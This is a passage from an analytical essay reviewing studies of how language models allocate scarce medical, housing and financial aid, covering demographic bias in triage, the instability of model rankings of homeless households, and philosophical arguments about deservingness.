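The audit by Gandhi and Balas, in which major donors did badly, also covers race, gender, age, dress, occupation, fame and connections. They created 8,748 patients from every combination of eight attributes and paired them separately for each of seven kinds of help. One patient might be a 90-year-old Asian woman in professional dress who has an hourly service job, knows someone at the hospital and donates small amounts to it.

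The seven kinds of help were:

- a place with a complex-care team;
- admission to a home monitoring programme;
- a place on an intensive social-work caseload;
- an early specialist appointment;
- fast-track behavioural health care;
- a grant for rehabilitation technology;
- financial support from the hospital's foundation.

The model had to choose one patient from each pair and give both a priority score. The prompt stated that the two patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. Each pair differed in at least two attributes, which disguised the audit.

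The odds of selection are the chance of getting the help divided by the chance of not getting it. An odds ratio is the factor by which an attribute multiplies those odds, compared with a reference level of the same attribute. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a patient with the attribute is chosen over a patient with the reference level, averaged over both orders of the two patients. With no preference, this chance would be 50 per cent.

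| Attribute (reference level) | Level | Odds ratio | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (White) | Indigenous | 16.48 | 80.7% |
| | Black | 8.07 | 66.3% |
| | Asian | 4.83 | 62.8% |
| Gender (man) | Non-binary | 3.72 | 60.0% |
| | Woman | 2.35 | 56.8% |
| Age (60) | 30 | 1.06 | 50.4% |
| | 90 | 0.23 | 41.1% |
| Appearance (casual) | Dishevelled | 1.93 | 53.8% |
| | Professional | 0.80 | 48.3% |
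| Occupation (hourly service work) | Unemployed | 0.68 | 47.4% |
| | High status | 0.06 | 30.5% |
| Connections (none) | Knows someone | 0.45 | 43.2% |
| | Friend of a leader | 0.12 | 30.6% |
| Fame (unknown) | Locally known | 0.46 | 44.2% |
| | Large following | 0.15 | 33.9% |
| Donations (none) | Small and regular | 0.71 | 47.2% |
| | Major | 0.09 | 32.0% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between ages 30 and 60. The odds ratios look more extreme than the chances because the model so often chose whoever came first that even a strong preference for one patient changed the outcome in only some of the prompts. Without this order effect, an odds ratio of 16.48 would raise an even chance to 94 per cent.

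The model favoured racial minorities, women and non-binary people, and disfavoured people with prestige, fame or connections. Hospitals, by contrast, are known for giving prominent or well-connected patients quicker access. The model's treatment of connections also conflicts with CARIN, which would predict that insiders do better, because a friend of the hospital's leaders is the closest thing to an insider in this audit.

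A preference for the worse off doesn't explain every result. Unemployed patients did slightly worse than those in hourly service jobs, so the model put the working poor ahead of both the rich and the unemployed. That order is familiar from research on public opinion about welfare, though the penalty for unemployment was under three points. Patients aged 90 lost about nine points even though the prompt ruled out a worse prognosis.

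The penalty for a high-status job was largest when the help was money from the hospital's foundation, with an odds ratio of 0.014. The model may have inferred from their jobs that a banker needs a grant less than a cleaner does, even though their stated clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit were the same. Financial need is a weaker explanation for the effect of race, because every profile already gave the patient's occupation and Black patients had higher odds in all seven settings, from 5.82 times those of White patients for the specialist appointment to 14.17 times for behavioural health care.

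These figures probably overstate how unequally the model would treat patients in practice. Gandhi and Balas did not let it declare a tie, use a lottery or refer the case to a human, so even a slight preference could decide between patients with equal claims. The priority scores showed the same pattern. On the 100-point scale, Indigenous patients scored 16.9 points above White patients, Black patients 12.9 and Asian patients 9.3. But the model gave its scores and its choice in the same answer, so it may have adjusted one to match the other.

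The model chose the same patient in 92.9 per cent of repeats of an identical prompt, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The larger limitation is that Gandhi and Balas tested one version of one model on one day, 8 October 2025.

### What it means to send someone to urgent care

Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each written in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai, where they did the work, announced in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), the models also directed Black, unhoused and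 LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

Urgent care is scarce, but giving those patients more of it does not necessarily favour them. It would help a patient with a dangerous condition, while a patient who was never in danger may get a long wait, a bill and a procedure that carries its own risks. A mental health assessment could catch a real illness, or it could mean that the model attributes a physical complaint to the patient's state of mind.

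*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* covers 136,000 responses from ten models to gastroenterology cases. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control group, 1.49 times as high for low-income patients and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients.

The reason for a model's decision matters as well as the consequence. A model might send an unhoused patient to hospital because it gives that patient's claim more weight, which would be a deservingness judgment. Or it might do so because it predicts that the patient is sicker than the symptoms suggest, or can't get treatment anywhere else. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tried to narrow down the reason by using a single case and changing only a sentence about the patient's circumstances. The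 patient had had two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull.

Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23 per cent of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room, compared with 73 per cent of those in public housing. It rated the illness at about 8 out of 10 for severity in both groups, so its stated view of the danger doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63 per cent of patients with private insurance and every uninsured patient. Wong suggests that the models assume poorer patients can't get a follow-up appointment. That would be a sensible reason to send them to the emergency room in the United States, where emergency departments must treat people whether or not they can pay.

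Wong also counts GPT-5.4 mini among the models that favour poorer patients, but the model's results don't support that. It sent the patient described as uninsured to the emergency room every time, and its lowest rate, 87 per cent, was for a patient described as working two jobs without insurance. The 13-point gap is therefore between two descriptions of poor patients, and it could easily be due to chance because each description appeared only 30 times per model.

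Wong's strongest objection to calling the behaviour protective is that the symptoms warrant urgent evaluation for anyone. On that view, the poorer patients got the right advice and many richer patients were wrongly told to wait. Whether the gap benefits one group or fails the other therefore depends on what the case required, which is why *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* separates undertriage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) from overtriage (rating them as more urgent).

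Some of these shifts may also occur without any judgment about access or merit. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), models assessed a patient's severity differently when particular words appeared, whether the context was favourable or unfavourable. A model that associates a word with serious illness could raise the priority of anyone whose file contains it.

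### Race and sex in triage records

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used real emergency records. They wrote each of 205 cases in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. After they dropped cases with too much missing information, 2,280 versions remained. Seven models, all now old, rated each version's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

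| Model | Most urgent on average | Least urgent on average | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women, 2.38 | White men, 3.05 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women, 2.17 | American Indian men, 2.80 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women, 2.52 | White and Asian men, 3.10 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men, 2.89 | American Indian men and women, 3.18 | 0.30 |
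| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men, 2.81 | Black men, 2.90 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women, 2.84 | Native Hawaiian men, 2.91 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men, 2.46 | White men, 2.52 | 0.06 |

In Lee and colleagues' results, White men came last in three of the seven models, once in a tie with Asian men, though the paper concludes that they came last in all seven. The paper also concludes that every model was biased, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two combined. Llama's differences were significant but were only a few hundredths of a level. In the three models with a significant sex difference, women got more urgent ratings than men.

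When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, the largest gap, between Native Hawaiian women and White men, fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. They suggest that safety training may have produced the preferences by overcorrecting when it taught models to avoid harming minorities. Gandhi and Balas raise the same possibility for their own results but conclude that their data can't confirm it. Testing the idea would require comparing a model before and after such training, which neither team did.

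### Needs and referrals in Chinese models

The direction often differed in Liu, Zheng and colleagues' *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), which tested three Chinese models, Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite and Baichuan2-turbo. In the part on patients' needs, the models read eight cases and rated their agreement with 22 statements about the patient's honesty, understanding, relationships, pain and treatment. Liu and colleagues varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and kept 51,039 valid answers.

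At least one of these characteristics changed the ratings on 13 of the 22 statements. Sex and insurance each affected seven, income six, ethnicity four and education three. Baichuan's ratings changed on 13 statements, Qwen's on nine and Ernie's on five. The models rated the relationships of minority, low-income and uninsured patients as less healthy, and agreed more with treating men's pain than women's. The pain differences were small, 4.25 against 4.12 out of 5 in one case and 3.24 against 3.07 in another. With this many answers, even slight shifts are statistically significant.

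When asked for diagnoses and treatment plans in a separate part of the study, the models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones, 1.1 points more often for ethnic minorities than for Han Chinese, and 0.8 points more often for patients on low incomes. The insurance gap was significant in 16 of 19 cases and came mainly from Qwen.

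Liu and colleagues interpret a referral as a sign that the hospital is turning away someone who might not pay, though an American reader might see it as extra care. In Wong's case, too, poorer patients were the ones sent elsewhere, to a department obliged to treat them. An auditor who counted referrals without knowing the health system could score the same behaviour as generosity in one country and refusal in the other. The Chinese models also showed no significant differences in advanced imaging, unlike the models that Omar and colleagues tested.

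### Labels, names, postcodes and speech

All these audits state the patient's group outright, but real claimants often reveal it indirectly, through a name, an address or the way they write. Kearney and colleagues tested the effect of writing style with conversations from 1,396 people. Both of their models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they qualified for an American benefit, although gender was not an eligibility criterion. The average effect was small. They plot it on a scale that runs to about 0.05 in log odds, which is little more than one percentage point if yes and no were equally likely.

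An average can hide larger shifts in opposite directions. Kearney and colleagues also measured the share of questions that the models answered significantly differently for users of different groups. Across the subjects they tested, this share exceeded half in some comparisons of Black with White users and of women with men. On the benefit questions, Qwen3 was much more sensitive to the user's group than Llama 3. On medical questions, both models were generally more likely to advise non-White users to seek care. Several audits that used explicit racial labels found differences in the same direction.

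| Signal | Example | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "Indigenous"; "I live in public housing" | Up to 31 percentage points in selection (Gandhi and Balas) and 50 in referral (Wong) |
| Postcode | A ZIP code in the South Bronx | 11 percentage points in one model, no reliable effect in two (Wong) |
| Name | Aisha Washington | 0.09 points on a five-point scale (Lukk) |
| Earlier conversation | The user's own messages | About one percentage point on benefit eligibility (Kearney and colleagues) |

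Most of these rows come from different models and tasks, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. Wong's comparison is the cleanest because it kept the symptoms and models the same. Across six pairs of rich and poor American ZIP codes, Gemini sent 75.1 per cent of patients from the poor areas to the emergency room and 63.7 per cent from the rich ones, and the rate was higher for the poor area in every pair. Claude's recommendations, which had varied strongly with insurance, did not differ between rich and poor ZIP codes. A ZIP code can also suggest race or a crowded city, so Gemini's gap does not necessarily reflect income.

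None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to patients with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access or location. A clinician reading the explanations could not have told that the address mattered. Wong then told the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address when judging urgency. The instruction cut Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points and eliminated Claude's response to stated circumstances.

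Dialect may count against a claimant even when an explicit identity label counts in their favour. Kearney and colleagues cite research in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English than for those who wrote in standard English. They also cite a comparison of the same dialects that found no significant difference in advice on where to live or study. A model that ranks a patient higher for being described as Black could still mark down an appeal written in African American English, and an audit that uses only labels would not detect this.

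Explicit labels change models' decisions more reliably than names or postcodes do. Several models favour patients labelled as disadvantaged in the prompt over White or well-off ones when choosing between patients or judging how urgently they need care, though this tendency is weak or absent in others. It also doesn't extend to every kind of help, since richer patients got more scans and women got less encouraging answers about benefits. The evidence for a marked penalty for high rank comes from the single model that Gandhi and Balas tested.

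### Nationality, migration status and religion

There is much less evidence on identity in its original sense of shared membership. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes an earlier test, KillBench, in which a model that had to make life-or-death triage choices showed bias by nationality and religion. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, which studied immigration rather than aid, most effects of an applicant's country were not significant.

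*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models decided for and against members of different groups in moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided in favour of Muslim people in 15.2 per cent of cases and against them in 7.9 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 also favoured them, by 4.8 and 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek decided against Hispanic people in 25.6 per cent of cases and for them in 9.7 per cent. These dilemmas were not requests for aid, so the results don't show how a charity's model would treat a Muslim applicant.

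In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing how the payer's identity affects allocation. They gave six models 40 scenarios about allocating resources and told them which of 50 groups the audience belonged to, including eight religions and philosophical beliefs. They put this information either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains an organisation's standing instructions to the model and is usually hidden from users. Putting it in the system prompt could move the models' rankings further from the ones they gave without it than putting it in the user's message. A charity that described its donors as Christian in the system prompt might therefore unintentionally change who gets its money.

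To test for welfare chauvinism, an auditor would have to vary the nationality of both the payers and the claimants. Suppose a Danish tenant and a German tenant each ask for $1,100, and a model has $1,100 to divide between them. It does this once for a fund that Danish residents pay for and once for a fund that German residents pay for. Both tenants live in the same town, and each fund's written rules cover them equally.

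| Who pays | Danish tenant | German tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Danish residents | $650 | $450 |
| German residents | $500 | $600 |

The Danish tenant gets $650 from the Danish fund and $500 from the German one. The average, $575, is $25 more than an equal share, which is a preference for Danes regardless of which fund pays. The $75 difference between each payment and that average is the effect of shared membership. An audit that used only the Danish fund would have found a $100 advantage over an equal share and couldn't have separated the two effects. Adding the same tenants' migration status, with their income and reason for moving held constant, would then show whether "undocumented" lowers the payment because the tenant is an outsider or because the model treats the tenant as at fault for being there.

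## Need and vulnerability

Need is the CARIN criterion that public agencies most readily write into their allocation rules. According to Petry, Hill and colleagues, the US federal housing department requires local planning bodies to run a shared intake system for homelessness services, called coordinated entry, which communities use to prioritise people by their mental, physical and social vulnerabilities. But people who agree on such a rule can still disagree about who is neediest.

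### Three households and one home

Suppose a city has one place in transitional housing, which combines longer-term housing with help from a caseworker. Households that miss out get a bed in an emergency shelter. Three households apply, and the city has these invented scores for them:

| Household | Hardship now (0 to 10) | Chance of homelessness again within two years, if sheltered | Same chance, if housed | Reduction |
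|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, a mother with two children, living in a car | 9 | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Baker, a man who has been homeless for years, in a shelter | 6 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Cole, aged 19, on a friend's sofa | 4 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Adams is worst off today, Baker is most at risk without the place, and Cole would gain the most from it. People use the word "need" for present hardship like Adams's, risk of future harm like Baker's, and expected benefit like Cole's. Expected benefit seems to belong on this list because it is hard to say that someone needs a service that would do nothing for them. In medicine, expected benefit depends on prognosis, which may explain why some older models gave a kidney to the lighter drinker.

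A city could also choose whoever is least likely to return once housed. That would be Adams, at 15 per cent, although Adams would probably have managed with the shelter and Cole probably would not.

Institutions differ on which of these they mean. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, point out that American homelessness services put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often favours whoever would improve most. Caseworkers can face both standards at once. Policies often tell them to house the most vulnerable, but the outcomes used to evaluate their work favour people who would benefit most, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Rank?*

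Software can hide the choice. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises risk models for combining two steps, predicting who is at risk and deciding who should get help. Someone could accept the 80 per cent forecast for Baker and still reject the decision to give Baker the place because of it.

The forecasts are also weak. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) compared conventional machine learning with small and large language models. XGBoost, a conventional method, made the best 12-month forecasts. They are useful for outreach, but only about one in five of the 0.5 per cent of veterans it rated most at risk became homeless within the year.

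### Caseworkers and vulnerability scores

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion over how they apply policy. The Danish caseworkers who decided whether to sanction Mathias are an example.

In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned homeless households to services between 2007 and 2014 without an explicit formula. The researchers trained software to predict the assignments from 34 facts about each household, and measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC). For transitional housing, AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen household that got it a higher score than a randomly chosen household that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

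Simple rules with at most four steps scored 0.87 in predicting caseworkers' decisions for transitional housing and 0.76 for emergency shelter. More complex software scored 0.94 and 0.95, so the decisions were highly predictable. Some of that predictability may come from which programmes had beds for men, women or young people, since the simple rules use sex and age.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler treated assignments that the simple rules predicted wrongly as uses of discretion. Most involved less vulnerable households. Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more from it than randomly chosen households, while those moved down stood to lose about as much as randomly chosen ones. The caseworkers seem to have recognized which households would benefit more, though the benefits are a model's estimates.

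Federal policy later required communities to prioritise by assessed vulnerability, and many adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Two organisations created it in 2013 by merging their separate tools (Moses and Oliva, 2022, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*). It has versions for single adults, families and young people. Staff with little training can administer it, and a fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. A single adult who scores 8 or more is in the high-priority band.

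Several questions cover conduct that would lower deservingness under the control criterion, such as selling prescribed painkillers, spending a night in jail, or losing an apartment through drinking or drugs. These count as signs of vulnerability on the questionnaire. The tenant who lost a job by turning up drunk might therefore rank higher on an official list because of the drinking that puts readers off.

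Critics say that the VI-SPDAT oversimplifies complex needs, is biased against some groups and predicts outcomes poorly. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* reports that Black people are 9 per cent of the population of Los Angeles and 30 per cent of its homeless people, and that an official committee there called in 2018 for research into whether the tool treats them unequally. OrgCode, a consultancy that helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced in December 2020 that communities should phase it out. Scores can also depend on who asks the questions. A study of the wider family of SPDAT questionnaires, summarised in the housing coalition NLIHC's newsletter *Memo to Members*, found that they were most reliable in their longer forms and when the same provider did the reassessment. A model that disagrees with a VI-SPDAT score is therefore not necessarily wrong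 about need.

### Whom eight models would house

*Street-Level AI* tested both how models choose between kinds of need and how they assess need. To test the first, Pokharel and colleagues reused ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment, in which 458 online workers had decided which household in each pair should get transitional housing and which should go to an emergency shelter. Eight models that are now old, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, judged each pair ten times.

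When given only facts such as income, disability and number of children, each model tended to give the same answer every time a pair of households was repeated. But across the ten pairs, each model sometimes favoured the more vulnerable household and sometimes the one likely to do better. Lay people's choices had been similarly mixed.

The researchers then replaced the facts with forecasts of each household's risk of returning to homelessness. Seven of the eight models now consistently favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one in 94 per cent of its choices. People had also become consistent when they saw only forecasts, but some consistently favoured the lower-risk household and others the higher-risk one. Making forecasts before choosing had shifted about a third of people towards favouring good outcomes, but asking the models to do the same changed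 little.

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models are not dissimilar from lay people, which seems fair as a description of how consistent the models were. However, a service that replaced a mixed group of caseworkers with one of those seven models would lose those who favour the vulnerable, in line with federal policy. Ten pairs are too few to say how often this would matter.

### Two rankings of the same people

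A housing service needs an ordered list, and asking a model to sort hundreds of files at once is unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues therefore built each list from comparisons of two households at a time:

1. They selected each possible pair with a probability of 40 per cent. For 325 single adults, who form 52,650 pairs, this gives about 21,000 comparisons.
2. For each selected pair, the model read both sets of questionnaire answers and chose one household for transitional housing.
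3. A method called Rank Centrality combined the choices. It can be pictured as a walker who keeps moving from a household to one that the model preferred to it. The share of time the walker spends at each household in the long run is that household's score.

A household scores well under this method if it beats others that also win often. The researchers applied it to records from 2021 to 2024 for 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the records confidential, they used two models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Both are small, older models, far weaker than the best models of 2026.

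Each model ranked each group twice. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Group | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT, each run | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT, each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
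| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

In the records, 68 of the single adults received intensive housing support. If the city had instead given it to the top 68 on Llama's first list, only about 22 of them would also have been in the top 68 on Llama's second list, by a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores. The rankings agreed no better with a second official measure, a medical frailty score (correlations between −0.03 and 0.16).

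Noise explains part of the disagreement with the official scores. As a rule of thumb, a ranking's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its correlation with a repeat of itself. That limit is about 0.5 (√0.25) for Llama's rankings of the single adults and below 0.2 for DeepSeek's rankings of the young people.

But noise pulls correlations towards zero, and Llama's were negative in every group, with 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero in five of the six. The prompt may be one reason. It asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, shortly after mentioning forecasts of who would need services again, and didn't say to put the most vulnerable first. A model that favoured households likely to do well would get negative correlations even if it assessed vulnerability perfectly. Llama may also have marked people down for the drug use and jail stays that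 raise a VI-SPDAT score, which would be a deservingness judgment. The study didn't test either explanation.

The researchers looked for the answers that best predicted a household's rank. These changed from run to run, and several were blank responses. Among families, living in a car had a coefficient of −0.01 in one Llama run and 0.15 in the other. Many of the published coefficients are close to zero, so it is safer to conclude that no stable criterion emerged than to interpret any particular answer.

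The rankings also did little to predict whom caseworkers housed. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.69, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek 0.52 in one run and 0.51 in the other. For families and young people, the official scores and the models all fell between 0.51 and 0.57. Who gets housed depends heavily on what is vacant that week, so even an excellent measure of need might not do much better.

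Llama's AUC of 0.62 is odd because its ranking runs against the VI-SPDAT, and so should tend to do worse than chance where the VI-SPDAT does better. All 18 published AUCs are above 0.5, even those for rankings that were close to random. The researchers may have scored each ranking in whichever direction gave the higher AUC. If so, the single adults whom caseworkers housed may have tended to rank low on Llama's lists.

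### The same model with a clearer question

*Can LLMs Rank?* used the same St. Louis records a year later and reported far more stable results, again with small models. Both studies included Llama 3 8B and sampled 40 per cent of pairs.

| Llama 3 8B, agreement between two runs | *Street-Level AI* (Spearman) | *Can LLMs Rank?* (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.88 |
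| Young people | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order in two lists minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is usually lower than Spearman's measure, so the switch can't explain the improvement. Agreement ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93 across the three models in the later study. At Llama's level of agreement for single adults, roughly 62 of the top 68 people would remain in the top 68 from one run to the next.

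The new prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years despite getting help now, so the model no longer had to choose between kinds of need. It also told the model to avoid moral judgments, asked for a short justification and allowed ties. The researchers set a low temperature, which reduces the role of chance. They found that asking for a justification made the answers more consistent, but they didn't measure how much each change contributed. The instability in *Street-Level AI* came at least partly from how the question was asked, so it is weak evidence that language models can't rank need consistently.

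Stable lists can still rest on contradictory choices. A model might prefer Adams to Baker, Baker to Cole, and Cole to Adams, which no ranking can respect. Pokharel and colleagues counted these circular triads and converted the count into a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − *T* / *T*max

where *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*max is the largest number possible. For long lists, ζ is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of all triads that are circular. Coin flips would make a quarter of triads circular and give a ζ of about 0. The models scored from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2 to 5 per cent of their triads were circular.

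Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most stable lists for all three groups of households and a set of emergency patients, but had the lowest ζ in three of these four cases. Llama had the highest ζ in all four. Stability and ζ can diverge because each household takes part in many comparisons, about 130 for a single adult, and errors in individual choices average out. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend checking both. A service can first compare all 435 pairs among 30 households and calculate ζ. More comparisons won't remove the contradictions if ζ is low, but the service should collect more if ζ is high and repeated lists disagree.

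A ranking could pass both checks and still be wrong, because a model that always put Black families last would be consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* also did not compare its lists with the official VI-SPDAT scores, so nobody knows whether Llama's stable ranking still conflicts with them.

### Newer models in the emergency room

No known study has tested a leading 2026 model on homelessness records. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models' assessments of need separately from their decisions. They gave models short cases written by clinicians and asked how likely each patient was to need emergency care. In separate sessions, they asked whether to send the patient to an emergency department.

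GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the smaller GPT-5 mini ranked patients well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. That test was easier than its size suggests, because its 576 texts, 64 of them emergencies, were variations on a smaller set of cases. There were apparently 16 variations of each case, which would mean only four different emergencies. In a larger set that included patients on whom doctors had been unsure, the AUCs were still good, at 0.88 to 0.94.

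The models differed more in what they did with these assessments. Suppose a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The model should then refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

1 / (1 + *k*).

The threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, if *k* is 10, and 50 per cent if *k* is 1. Two models that both put a patient's chance at 20 per cent would disagree about the referral if they used those two thresholds. Yamin and colleagues used each model's estimates and decisions to work out the *k* that best explained its behaviour. With no instructions about priorities, *k* varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. When the researchers stated a value for *k*, most models adjusted in the right direction, but the Claude models adjusted too little.

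An auditor who saw only the referrals could easily mistake a difference in *k* for a difference in judging need. Likewise, in the three-household case, a model that houses Cole may have misjudged Baker's risk, or it may have judged the risk correctly and given more weight to benefit.

These results suggest that newer models could assess vulnerability better than the small ones in the St. Louis study. But emergency care is an easier test, because doctors can often agree on who needs an ambulance, while there is no comparable standard for judging which of two aid applicants is needier.

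### Why unreliable rankings matter for other cues

If differences in need barely affect a model's choices, an irrelevant cue can decide more cases. Rank Centrality is closely related to a model of choice in which each household has a strength θ, and household *i* is chosen over household *j* with probability θ*i* / (θ*i* + θ*j*). Suppose the less needy of two households writes a thank-you note, and the note doubles its strength.

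| How strongly the model registers need | Needier household wins, no note | Needier household wins, rival writes a note |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly (strengths 50 to 1) | 98% | 96% |
| Barely (strengths 1.5 to 1) | 60% | 43% |

The note carries the same weight in both rows, but the needier household loses 2 percentage points in the first and 17 in the second. A cue that seems harmless when need differs sharply could therefore decide many close cases. This doesn't prove that unreliable models are swayed by thanks, since a model that answered at random would ignore the note as well as need. *Street-Level AI* didn't vary any cue on its own. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, adding social details such as unstable housing sometimes changed the urgency that small open models assigned.

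An auditor can also mistake random variation between runs for the effect of a change in the files. Suppose someone ranks the 325 single adults with Llama and the original prompt, adds the word "undocumented" to half the files, and ranks them again. About 46 of the top 68 people would change even if the word had no effect. With the later prompt, about six would change. An auditor should therefore first measure how much the rankings vary when the files stay the same, then rank both versions enough times to distinguish the word's average effect from that variation.

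## Should deservingness affect who gets aid?

An audit can show that a model gives the laid-off tenant $200 more than the tenant who drank, but not whether the charity should want that. Philosophers, political theorists and doctors argued about whether deservingness should affect aid long before anyone could ask a language model to allocate it. Five of their arguments apply to the rent fund. Each appears below as a list of premises, since people who reject the conclusion usually disagree with one particular premise.

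### Those who pay should decide

1. Taxpayers and donors fund the aid, so they may decide what it is for.
2. Most of them think that claimants who are not to blame, or who are trying to get by, should come first.
3. Whoever distributes other people's money should distribute it as those people would want.
4. So aid should go first to the claimants whom the payers judge more deserving.

Surveys of the public support premise 2. The argument is most persuasive as a point about democracy, because voters decide which risks they will cover together. Even Anderson, a philosopher who strongly opposes sorting the poor by blame, accepts this in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), writing that if citizens vote to leave plastic surgery out of a national health plan, it is hard to see how anyone could complain of injustice. The American doctors Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler made a practical version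 of the argument in *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?* (1991). They argued that transplantation depends on public support, which might fall if heavy drinkers competed equally with patients who were not to blame for their illness.

Premise 3 is the weak one, because some of what payers want is indefensible. The Germans and Americans who marked down men for resigning also marked down men from certain countries. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, takes up John Rawls's point that pleasure in discriminating against others should carry no weight when we work out what is just. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle rationed dialysis machines partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. A critic wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) recall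 in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*.

A defender can reply that only some judgments count, namely those that the payers would be willing to adopt as a public rule, which claimants could read and challenge. An unemployment insurance scheme that withholds benefits after misconduct passes this test. But the reply changes the argument. It now supports following a rule that the payers have adopted, and gives no support to a model that guesses how donors would feel about a particular tenant. (Who has the authority to write such rules is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

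### Justice compensates for bad luck, not for choices

The next position, luck egalitarianism, relies on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck, which affects people whatever they do, and option luck, which is the outcome of a risk they could have avoided taking.

1. It is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through brute luck.
2. It is not unjust for people to be worse off because of their own genuine choices, if they had the same access to good options as everyone else.
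3. Someone who makes others pay for an easily avoidable loss takes unfair advantage of them.
4. Scarce aid should remedy injustice before it does anything else.
5. So aid should go to the unlucky before it goes to those who chose badly.

Cohen compares two people who each need twice the normal income to live as well as others. One spends half of it on kidney dialysis. The other buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, and can't be bothered to walk to the street market. Most people who care about equality would help the first and resent paying for the second. Cohen's general test is whether the person could have avoided the disadvantage or could overcome it now. Someone who could have avoided it has no claim of justice. Someone who couldn't have avoided it but could now overcome it can ask for help with the effort, and usually for no more than that.

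Conservatives complain that welfare states reward irresponsibility. Luck egalitarianism appeals to many people on the left because it lets them reply that a luck egalitarian welfare state would not.

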